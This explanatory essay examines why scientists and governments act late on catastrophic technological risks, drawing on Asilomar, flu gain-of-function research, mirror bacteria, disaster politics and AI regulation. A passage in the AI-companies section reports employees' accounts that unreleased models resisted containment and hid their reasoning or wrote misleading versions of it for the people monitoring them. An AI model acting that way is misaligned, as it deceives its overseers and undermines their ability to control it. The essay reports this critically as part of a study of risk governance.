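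How the question is put also matters. At Castle Bravo, the useful answer came from asking for the highest yield the designers could not rule out. Ord and colleagues recommend having other scientists repeat the calculations independently, and splitting a review between a "blue team" that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red team" that tries to show there is a danger. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, an earlier critique of the Brookhaven review, gives a reason why scientists need to be pushed to look for danger. In everyday research they rightly drop an idea that has a 1 percent chance of being true, but when ruling out a global catastrophe, even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high". A red team from the same profession may share the blue team's blind spots, and its members may worry about their careers, so it reduces the chance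 of a missed flaw but does not eliminate it.

Even with a perfect review, Brookhaven would still have had to decide whether a ceiling of 120 expected deaths was low enough. Kent calculated that a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe consistent with official policy on radiation hazards would be about 1 in 10^15 per year, even if nobody placed any value on future generations. The CERN group's ceiling was about two million times higher. The physicists and administrators at Brookhaven had settled the acceptable level among themselves. Kent wanted society to agree on one before anyone proposed a risky experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the result.

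## Why do expert communities struggle to warn others and restrain themselves?

The physicists at Brookhaven reviewed the danger of their collider after newspaper reporters began asking about it. Usually nobody asks, so a scientist who suspects that a line of research could end in disaster has to decide whether to tell anyone, and whether to give up work that is interesting, well funded and probably harmless.

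### Fifteen conversations

For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 people who worked on AI or on biotechnology involving pathogens, more than a third of them at the top of their field. They found a pronounced "engineering mindset", a love of understanding and building things that leaves little curiosity about rules. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and would have preferred not to think about it at all. A computer scientist said that colleagues knew somebody would have to build institutions to control what they were making, but thought of this as "somebody else's job".

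Many of the same people had lively opinions about how to govern a neighbouring field. One, who had watched safety norms develop for made-to-order DNA, was amazed that the design of new proteins had none. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "Collingridge misalignment", after David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time people understand a technology's effects, it may be too entrenched to change. Early on, the researchers building a technology have the most influence over its direction but often the least interest in using that influence, while the scientists who are interested work in other fields.

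Under self-governance, a profession or industry sets rules and enforces them on its own members. The interviewees described it as something they had ended up with more than fought for. "We can't get anyone else to govern us," one biologist said. Their best example was a consortium of companies that sell synthetic DNA and screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Membership was voluntary and covered about 80 percent of orders, so a customer refused by every member could still try the companies that handled the other 20 percent. One of its founders had to confront people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a client who then released it.

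Money and prestige also pull people away from safety work. Interviewees said that technical jobs pay best, and one described experts leaving Washington for California because of the salaries. Another wanted better ways to predict what a DNA sequence might do from the sequence alone, which would make screening more reliable, but said that funders preferred "sexier" projects. University researchers thought their own incentives were better, and one microbiologist explained that "if you don't respect the rules, you won't get the funding."

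Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are. Nathan and Hyams found the interviewees through contacts and referrals, and people who agree to an interview about global catastrophe are probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues. Four fifths worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union. Their harshest remarks were about other scientists who weren't interviewed, and Nathan and Hyams admit they can't tell whether those scientists are indifferent or just never mention their worries to each other. The interviews also took place before the AI boom that followed ChatGPT, and AI researchers have become much more vocal since. In July 2026, for example, more than a thousand company employees made a public statement.

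### The price of a false alarm

Experts who are worried in private may stay silent in public because a warning about an unlikely danger will usually look mistaken. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hold back such warnings because they fear being blamed if nothing happens. They expect to be called alarmist and held responsible for the wasted money.

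In one of the studies, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a terrible new virus within three years. A $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the harm. If the virus would kill 2 million people, the programme would save an average of 100,000 lives at $100,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of US health regulation. But there was a 95 percent chance that the virus would never appear and the expert's warning would have cost the country $10 billion for nothing. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their willingness to warn at 4.56 if they would be publicly named and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

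Another study compared a storm that had a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99 percent chance of killing 1 million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to keep their names off the warning about the unlikely storm. A sample of 500 AI researchers also expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely major harm than about a likely moderate one. They had some reason to expect this, because people, including judges and lawyers, evaluate a warning more harshly when the disaster doesn't happen.

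These situations were imagined, and even under their own names, participants leaned towards warning on average. The reluctance is therefore moderate, but it could still matter a lot when only a few people know about a danger. People are also most reluctant to warn first, since participants were much more willing to warn once somebody else had. Stating the odds helps a little, because a warner who had said all along that the disaster was unlikely received less blame when it didn't happen.

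Caviola and colleagues recommend official systems that let experts warn anonymously. These would probably bring in more warnings, but recipients would know less about who sent them and why.

### Why listeners may be right to shrug

The Trojan princess Cassandra foresaw disasters, but nobody believed her. In *Cassandra's Curse* (2022), the economist Philippe Colo offered a reason why sensible people might ignore a competent, well-meaning expert. Colo and Pommey developed the idea further in *Communication Failure* (2026), with climate change as the main application.

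In their model, n people each choose how much to do of something that benefits them but adds to a danger they all share. They could equally be companies or countries. Person i gets

u = B(e) − φ(ω) × D

where B(e) is the private benefit of that person's own activity e, D is the damage from everybody's activity together, and φ(ω) is how badly one unit of damage hurts one person. Only the expert knows ω, the true state of the world. The expert wants the best total result for everyone and can say anything, but can't prove it.

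Each person counts only the harm to themselves, φ, while the expert counts the harm to all of them, n × φ. The expert would therefore like people to do less of the activity than they would choose even if they knew the whole truth. They realise this and suspect exaggeration. Under mild technical conditions, Colo and Pommey prove that no message can convey anything at all if

average φ that people expect ≤ n × lowest φ they think possible

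Suppose the harm could be anything from 1 to 10, with every value equally likely, so that people expect 5.5 on average. With six people, the right-hand side is 6 and communication fails. Even if the true harm were only 1, the expert would want each person to act as if it were 6, because each person's actions harm all six. People already act as if it were 5.5, and good news would make them less careful. The expert would therefore raise the alarm whatever the true harm was, so people would learn nothing from it.

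If the harm might be close to zero, the expert can regain a little credibility. With 100 people and a range from nearly 0 to 10, the expert's message can at most tell listeners whether the harm is above or below about 0.05. Listeners might believe the expert who says the harm is almost zero, but they could never learn whether it was 1 or 10.

Colo and Pommey think that real experts mostly tell the truth and merely "speak into the wind". However, the result assumes that nobody can check the expert's claim, that everyone knows the expert cares about the total, and that the listeners are selfish and cause the harm themselves. These assumptions fairly describe rival laboratories or companies hearing that they are all taking too much risk. They fit a national government less well. A government that counts the harm to all its citizens wants what the expert wants, at least for dangers that stay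 within its borders, so it has no reason to expect exaggeration.

The model also leaves out reputation. Experts who will suffer for a false alarm have less reason to raise one, which makes their warnings easier to believe. The blame that keeps people quiet in the studies by Caviola and colleagues therefore also helps make public warnings credible, and anonymity removes that blame. An anonymous system would work best for people who can attach evidence that others can test, such as a measurement or a flaw in a calculation, and would help less for those who have only a hunch based on their expertise.

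### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists who cannot persuade anyone else can still stop their own work. Molecular biologists did this in the 1970s, and people have cited their example ever since.

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had shown how to join pieces of DNA from different sources. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco then got bacteria to copy such combinations. According to *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023), scientists discussed the work at a conference in 1973, and some of them wrote to the US science academies asking for a study of the hazards. Berg and others then wrote a second letter calling on colleagues to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. They did this before anyone had been harmed or had performed the potentially dangerous experiments. As far as anyone can tell, every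 laboratory complied.

The meeting took place in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. After three days the participants agreed to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to develop safer host organisms. They also agreed to keep deferring the most worrying work, including experiments with DNA from dangerous pathogens. The recommendations became the basis of American regulation and influenced rules in many other countries. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, soon issued guidelines that have been in force for nearly fifty years. In August it published a draft policy to replace them (NIH, 2026).

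The field was new and only a few laboratories could do the work, so the unilateralist's curse was weaker than it would have been with dozens. There was also little money to lose, since Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the company that made the technique into a business, until 1976. And Berg was asking for a delay until a meeting could be held, which is much easier to accept than giving up the work for good.

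The participants kept the problem small enough to solve. According to Sundaram, about 150 molecular biologists attended, along with a few lawyers, some journalists and one bioethicist. Biological warfare and gene therapy were not on the agenda. Critics have wondered whether the scientists were trying to head off stricter rules from outside. That may well have been one motive, but the pause delayed experiments they wanted to do, and the rules that followed placed real limits on their work.

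Biologists may have learned the wrong lesson from recombinant DNA. It turned out to be quite safe, and one scientist whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought the profession had concluded that there was never anything to worry about. But the precautions were reasonable given what people knew in 1975.

### Flu experiments and the people who pay for them

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to understand how such viruses might begin to pass between humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

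This time the argument started after the experiments. Alarm in the press and among other scientists held up publication, and in January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work. But both papers appeared later that year, and the pause ended after about twelve months. According to Nathan and Hyams, the dispute split the research community. Those who ran the experiments said that their critics overstated the chance of an escape and ignored improvements in laboratory security.

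Restraint was harder here than at Asilomar. The experts disagreed about whether the work was dangerous at all. The specialists who would have had to stop had worked on it for years, and they could point to a benefit that would be lost, better preparation for a pandemic. A pause also could not undo the discovery, since others now knew that it was possible.

The US government, which paid for much of the research, took the decisive steps. In 2014 it stopped funding certain experiments that made flu and some other viruses more dangerous. It replaced this pause with case-by-case reviews in 2017 and adopted a broader policy in 2024. In 2025 President Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful. On 20 July 2026 the government went further with a policy (United States Government, 2026) that NIH's *Release of the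 U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first explicit prohibition of such work.

The policy bars federal money for research that has any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The list includes making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. Work that might produce such an outcome needs a recommendation from an independent review body, which should normally reply within 90 days. A researcher who fails to recognise and report a forbidden result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

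Yet researchers must still make the first judgement by assessing their own proposals and certifying in writing whether the work falls under the policy. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. The rule therefore depends on the expertise and candour of the people it restrains. It also gives them a reason to avoid borderline work, because it is hard to tell what the policy covers and the penalty for a wrong "no" is severe.

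The new US policy on high-risk pathogen research worries even people who wanted tighter control. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist and longstanding critic of risky pathogen research, thought it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Agencies had suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban on "dangerous" gain-of-function research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign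 collaboration* that it would be better to invest in safe facilities and training.

Control of funding is an effective way to restrain universities that depend on federal grants, and these universities must also report risky work funded by others. Institutions with no federal money do not have to comply, though the government "strongly" encourages them to and warns that failing to do so may count against them later. The ban also generally does not cover designing a new pathogen on a computer. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work.

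### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have tried to act much earlier on another danger. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise their targets partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it from spreading through people, animals and plants.

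CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms in December 2024, and that researchers in many countries have since taken up the question. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but abandoned the work. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making one would be a very bad idea.

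Mirror life does not exist yet but may be possible in ten to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND. So nobody has a product to protect, and hardly anyone has a career that depends on creating a mirror organism. Some of the people best placed to build one are asking others not to. The campaign has also had quick results. About nineteen months after the warning, the new US policy listed mirror organisms among the research that federal money may not support.

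Ireland (2026) observes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that stopping the development of mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Individual mirror molecules are harmless and could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide where to stop between a mirror molecule and a mirror cell. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some want to ban the research or restrict it heavily. Others think a ban would be premature, and as of September 2026 no government had passed a law against the work, according to 虎嗅网. The restraint also has to last for decades, while each useful advance in mirror chemistry brings a mirror cell a little closer and lets more laboratories attempt to make one.

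Biologists gave up the least in this case, where they agreed most strongly, and the most in the flu dispute. Stopping is easiest before anyone has built a career or a company on the work, but that is also when there is the least evidence of danger and anyone who warns of it is most likely to look foolish.

### What AI companies' employees know

The developers of the strongest AI models are long past the point when restraint would have been easy. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some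 models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

These employees have seen tests that no outsider has, but they do not decide what the company trains or sells. Researchers with direct knowledge told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. In 1974 a molecular biologist could postpone an experiment by not doing it, but an engineer who stops working on a large AI model barely delays it, because the company can assign someone else. Resigning may make things worse by removing a cautious person from discussions of the risks.

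The report has the weaknesses of any story based on unnamed sources. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Readers also cannot examine the tests, much like the listeners in Colo's model, who hear an alarming claim they cannot check. The executives are also aware of the problem. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

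Anthropic's point about internal models matters because if a company's experts blocked only a model's public release, much of the danger would remain. The company could still use the model for its own research, where a failure would be harder for outsiders to notice. To act on what they know, the experts would also need a say over training and internal use.

### More levers, and who should pull them

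Sundaram thinks accounts like these take too narrow a view of self-governance. For Sundaram, governance means everything that shapes a technology, including how universities train scientists, what professional bodies expect of them, what work conferences accept and whose money scientists take. People tend instead to picture a choice between leaving scientists alone and having a government police them, with Asilomar as the one admired exception.

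In interviews about community laboratories, where amateurs and professionals practise biology outside universities, Sundaram found some that screen applicants, require members to work in pairs or groups, and make a code of ethics a condition of joining. They do this partly because an accident at one laboratory could ruin the reputation of all. In AI, a leading research conference began requiring authors to discuss the wider consequences of their work in 2020. Scientists who are nervous about speaking alone can sign a joint pledge, which spreads the blame that one person would attract by giving a warning.

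This is a good answer to the engineering mindset, since teaching can change what young researchers regard as part of the job. It is a weaker answer for the AI companies, where many employees are already worried but lack power. Sundaram acknowledges this difficulty and distinguishes between being "an authority" on a subject and being "in authority". A doctoral student may care about the risks of a project, but the supervisor usually chooses it. The evidence is also more about practices than results. Nobody has measured how many accidents the community laboratories' codes prevent, and a person who wanted to do harm would not join. Sundaram argues for many overlapping kinds of control and does not offer self-governance as a replacement for law.

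A different objection is that experts should not have the last word even if they could agree and enforce their decision. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) raise this objection against scholars of existential risk, whose influence on governments is growing. Most of these scholars work at a few elite universities or around San Francisco, often with money from very rich donors. According to Cremer and Kemp, the field's most influential approach combines three uncommon beliefs: that the aim of ethics is to maximise total well-being, that humans should eventually become something more than human, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Under this approach's original definition of existential risk, a world that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would count as a catastrophe, just as extinction would.

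Most people would surely disagree with that, and they would have to live with any policy built on it. An expert community can therefore go wrong by demanding too much as well as too little. Someone who believes that trillions of future lives are at stake may accept surveillance or a halt to useful research that others would reject. The scientists in Nathan and Hyams's study hardly considered this problem. They took self-government to mean government by scientists. One of them, when asked, was in favour of letting everyone affected take part but struggled to see how it could work.

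Cremer and Kemp recommend that the field use a wider range of assumptions and let the public deliberate on which risks are worth taking. In the flu dispute, this would have helped people decide how large a chance of a laboratory escape to accept in exchange for a possible vaccine, a question on which virologists have no special authority. It would not have settled the dispute by itself, because much of the disagreement was about facts, such as how often viruses escape from laboratories. The public would also still depend on experts to explain what could go wrong, and some of the evidence, such as the exact changes that make a virus more contagious, is too dangerous to publish.

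## Why do governments act late when they have the power to act early?

Unlike companies and scientists, a government can tax everyone to pay for a vaccine stockpile, forbid an experiment no matter who funds it, and send inspectors into a factory. Even when experts warn of a serious danger, governments often don't use these powers until people have died. Elections explain part of the delay. Politicians also seldom know enough early on to write a good rule, and the people who know more have reasons to keep quiet.

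### What voters reward

Floods, storms and earthquakes happen often enough to show how voters treat a government that prepares for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties, and what the federal government had spent on disasters in each county during the three years before each vote. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result, and they allowed for national swings.

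The president's party gained votes in counties where the government spent more on relief. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. The extra spending came to $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million in damage, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences keep working after that cycle, and counting those later years, with allowances for interest and wear, raises the estimate to about $15 for each dollar.

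A president with $27,000 to spend could therefore gain one vote through relief, or prevent about $400,000 of damage and gain nothing. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent nearly sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness. (The $15 is an average, and the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones.)

Voters did not respond more to money spent just before an election, so simple forgetfulness does not explain the pattern. They rewarded relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments, so clearing debris for a whole town earned no votes.

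Even so, voters may favor prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent would do the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Ballot measures that paid for prevention passed about as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may never hear about prevention spending, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news.

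The two studies are compatible because a survey presents people with the choice directly, while an election campaign usually doesn't. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found much the same in municipal elections, where plans for preventing natural disasters protected local budgets but did not help mayors win re-election. If voters' ignorance is the problem, though, publicity might fix it. In the late 1990s the US Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that, compared with the previous election, the governing Democrats did 1.9 percentage points better in those communities than elsewhere, but could not rule out other causes.

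Voters probably reward governments even less for preventing an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster than for preventing a flood. People in a flood-prone county know what a flood is, and their levee protects them and their neighbours. A programme that prevents a pandemic protects everybody a little against something most of them have never thought about. Fear can reverse this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government spent heavily on airport security, and Healy and Malhotra think it may have spent too much. But fear fades with time. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, in answer to a slightly different question, only 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern.

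The study also covers only spending, whereas governments control dangerous technologies mostly through rules. It is good evidence that politicians gain little by preventing a disaster nobody has noticed, but it does not show that voters would punish them for trying.

### Success that nobody sees

If a president's programme halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance over a four-year term falls from about 3.9 percent to 2 percent. The programme therefore prevents a catastrophe in about one term in fifty. In the other terms, voters see either a quiet term they would have had anyway or a catastrophe that happened despite the programme. Even when the programme does prevent a catastrophe, voters see only a quiet term.

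The government must also pay for the programme at once, while most of the benefit comes later. If the programme lowers the risk evenly for a century, only 4 percent of its benefit comes before the next election. Many of the people who would gain most are not yet born, so they cannot vote.

Undemocratic governments also act late. The Soviet government, which did not have to win competitive elections, ran the reactor at Chernobyl that exploded in 1986. Its officials had careers to protect and production targets to meet, and the deadlines for those targets usually arrived before any disaster did.

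The Oxford brief of 2014 also blamed lobbying by the few industries that bear the costs of regulation. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and would be worth $50 to each of 330 million Americans. Its benefits would total $16.5 billion and its costs $5 billion. But each company would have reason to spend hundreds of millions to defeat the rule, while few citizens would give up more than an evening to defend it.

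Companies can also draft the rules themselves. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim is a critic, and Anthropic may have thought the stronger bill unworkable. Still, a private citizen who disliked the existing bill could hardly have circulated a replacement to lawmakers.

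People who each have a small stake can organise, but often only after a scare. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits of advanced AI. In the letter, which is on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), the coalition gave that summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts as its reasons.

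### Too early to know, too late to change

Even a government without elections or lobbyists would face the dilemma David Collingridge described. Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to regulate it well. By the time they know enough, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist change.

Governments may act late because they don't know which rule would prevent the harm, as well as whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case society will lose $40 billion unless the right rule was adopted in time. Adopting a rule now costs $1 billion. If it is certain to be the right rule, it saves an expected $4 billion and is well worth adopting. If regulators have only a one in five chance of choosing the right rule, the expected saving drops to $800 million, which is less than the rule costs,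 and waiting looks better.

Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. He distinguished two requirements for controlling a danger, knowing how it arises and having the means to act on it. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory may emit pollutants that chemists have studied for decades, so regulators can act without understanding the factory. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse, because serious accidents are rare and can start in many ways. Parson judged that governments have still controlled them well, because a limited number of competent organisations control the dangerous equipment and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules in principle.

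The difficult cases lack these advantages. Sometimes the harm arises in a way nobody knew about, as it did with chlorofluorocarbons. Sometimes it depends on how people choose to use a technology, as it does with smartphones. Some terms, such as "artificial intelligence" and "synthetic biology", cover so many activities that a law that uses them may restrict harmless work and miss the dangerous part.

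Parson proposed that governments take informed speculation more seriously, asking how people might want to use a new capability instead of waiting for proof of harm. Parson also proposed imposing controls earlier, sometimes on research itself, and accepting that some would turn out to be too strict. These controls would have to be easy to tighten, loosen or redirect as evidence came in, so legislatures would need to hand more decisions to technically competent agencies.

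Gene-editing kits for amateurs, which sold for about $200 when Parson was writing, show why governments might need to act early. Once thousands of people have such tools at home, no agency can watch them all. A government that hasn't stepped in by then can only hope that nobody misuses the tools.

Early control has drawbacks, as Parson acknowledged. It gives unelected officials more power and burdens researchers whose work may be harmless. It can also prolong the harm from older technologies, as Wildavsky warned. By one estimate that Parson cited, pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010. The United Nations estimate for eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl is about 4,000. A rule that kept coal plants running by delaying something safer could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

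The plan's weakest point is its promise to revise the rules. The industries in Collingridge's account would fight stricter ones. Loosening the rules may be no easier, because the public blames an agency for accidents it allows but seldom for delaying inventions.

### Why developers keep bad news to themselves

The company being regulated has run the tests, so it knows more about the danger than the regulator does. This problem is called information asymmetry. A regulator who knows too little could ask the company.

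Suppose a company will carry on as long as it thinks its technology has at least a 60 percent chance of being safe. The regulator also counts the harm to the public and would want at least 90 percent. The company's tests leave it 75 percent confident, but the regulator will stop the work if the company admits this, so the company reports 95 percent. The regulator expects the exaggeration, so it learns nothing from the report. The developer here has a reason to play down the danger, unlike the experts in Colo's model, who have a reason to exaggerate it.

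The regulator may not know what the company can find out, or how soon. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, therefore looked for the rule with the best worst-case result across all the ways the company's knowledge might develop. The rule they found combines a fixed fee for taking part in risky development with a hard limit on how far the development may go.

The fee is the same however much work the company does, so once the company has paid it, the fee doesn't affect when the company decides to stop. Below the limit, the company can respond freely to what it learns. If its confidence falls below 60 percent, it will give up, and the regulator would want it to, since the company is always keener to continue. Between 60 and 90 percent, the company wants to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would not. The hard limit is for this range, because a company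 that reaches it has to stop however confident it is.

A tax that rises with the amount of development can fail badly when only a disaster would reveal the danger. Each month without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, so it keeps paying the tax and developing until one comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a hard limit on development, the regulator's losses in such cases can be arbitrarily large. Trout's proposed fee for each large AI training run is such a tax, so on this analysis it would also need a ceiling on training.

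The regulator can move the limit as it learns more, but it should respond only to its own evidence, not the company's assurances. A government therefore needs its own experts, who can judge a technology without relying on its maker.

The model has one developer and a regulator who can measure the developer's progress and stop the work. Real regulators face several competing developers, some of whom may hide their work. With AI, it is unclear what to measure, since a system trained with less computing power may be more capable than one trained with more. A rule designed for the worst case will also hold back some technologies that would have been safe.

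### What policymakers told interviewers

Nathan and Hyams interviewed policymakers as well as scientists. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), they spoke to 16 people whose work touched on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or campaigning and research groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 into 2020, so some took place just before Covid-19 and others during it.

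Most doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe, and several thought that only a disaster would change them. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, a senior adviser recalled that the United States had rethought its domestic security only after the September 2001 attacks, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way. "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious," the adviser said, and by then it would be too late.

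The interviewees' explanations partly match the theory. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because they serve whole populations, while budgets go to more pressing demands and each emergency is treated as a surprise. A health security specialist described asking a finance ministry to fund "preparedness" and having no standard definition to give when officials asked what they would be buying.

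But one interviewee thought lack of time mattered as much as bad incentives, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Lawmakers' inattention can even help. Another interviewee persuaded a member of Congress's aide to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on one of these risks. The member neither understood the subject nor cared much about it.

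Nathan and Hyams distinguish neglect that happens almost by accident, which a persistent official can correct, from neglect that serves somebody's interests. Economic competition, military competition and the pressure of elections belong to the second kind. Several countries have created commissioners to represent future generations, but the interviewees did not mention them as a solution. They put more hope in codes of conduct, funders and institutions outside government.

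Sixteen people cannot represent all policymakers, and some of them did not work directly on catastrophic risks. Their belief that only disaster makes governments act is also an impression, and parts of the historical record contradict it.

### Acting before the first accident

In 1978 the United States banned most uses of chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol sprays. This was four years after Rowland and Molina published their hypothesis that these chemicals could destroy ozone, and seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The 1976 American rules for recombinant DNA and the 2026 ban on federal money for mirror organisms also came before anyone had been hurt.

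Civilian nuclear power is Parson's best example of early regulation. Regulators required several independent layers of protection in reactors without waiting to learn from a meltdown which ones were needed. Parson estimated zero expected deaths from the radiation released at Three Mile Island.

Governments had some advantages in these cases. Aerosol makers could switch to other propellants, and most of the risky biology depended on federal grants. Fear also helped, since voters in the 1970s already understood why a nuclear accident would be bad. These cases suggest that governments can act early when the danger is easy to picture and few groups control the dangerous work, or when stopping requires little sacrifice. They are weaker evidence that governments would act early on a profitable technology that millions of people already use.

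A successful precaution is also hard to tell from a false alarm. Recombinant DNA proved quite safe, so the 1976 rules may have prevented nothing. Parson conceded that the reviews of the most extreme research risks might have been little more than a ritual, and that humanity might just have been lucky.

### When the government is the danger

Governments also carry out and fund some of the potentially dangerous work they are expected to guard against. They built the hydrogen bomb and exploded it at Bikini Atoll, and they paid for the flu experiments and the collider at Brookhaven. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. No company can classify evidence of its own mistakes or shield itself from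 lawsuits on the same scale as a state.

A critic could reasonably conclude that the state should withdraw from this field and leave it to markets and scientists. Withdrawal is right for some activities, because a government that stops making a dangerous thing removes one source of risk without having to regulate anybody. President Nixon did this in 1969 when he ended the American biological weapons programme.

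As a general policy, withdrawal would do much less good. It would leave private companies' weak incentives unchanged, and the remedies, such as strict liability and compulsory insurance, need courts and laws. The government would also lose the power that grants give it over scientists. Some work on dangerous viruses would end, but the rest would move to private funders.

The danger of acting late is greatest when one body both promotes a technology and judges its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave reactor licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident. Splitting the two jobs is better than abolishing both, although it works less well for weapons programmes, where secrecy excludes most outsiders.

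### AI laws at the end of 2026

Private companies do most of the dangerous development in AI, and some governments acted before any catastrophe. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The first draft, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators worked out most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the EU started early but did not foresee which systems it would need to regulate.

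The final Act is closer to what Parson recommended. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can change that threshold without a new law. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers that break the rules can face fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

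In 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York followed in December. California's law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions. The law is useful mainly because it makes companies disclose this information.

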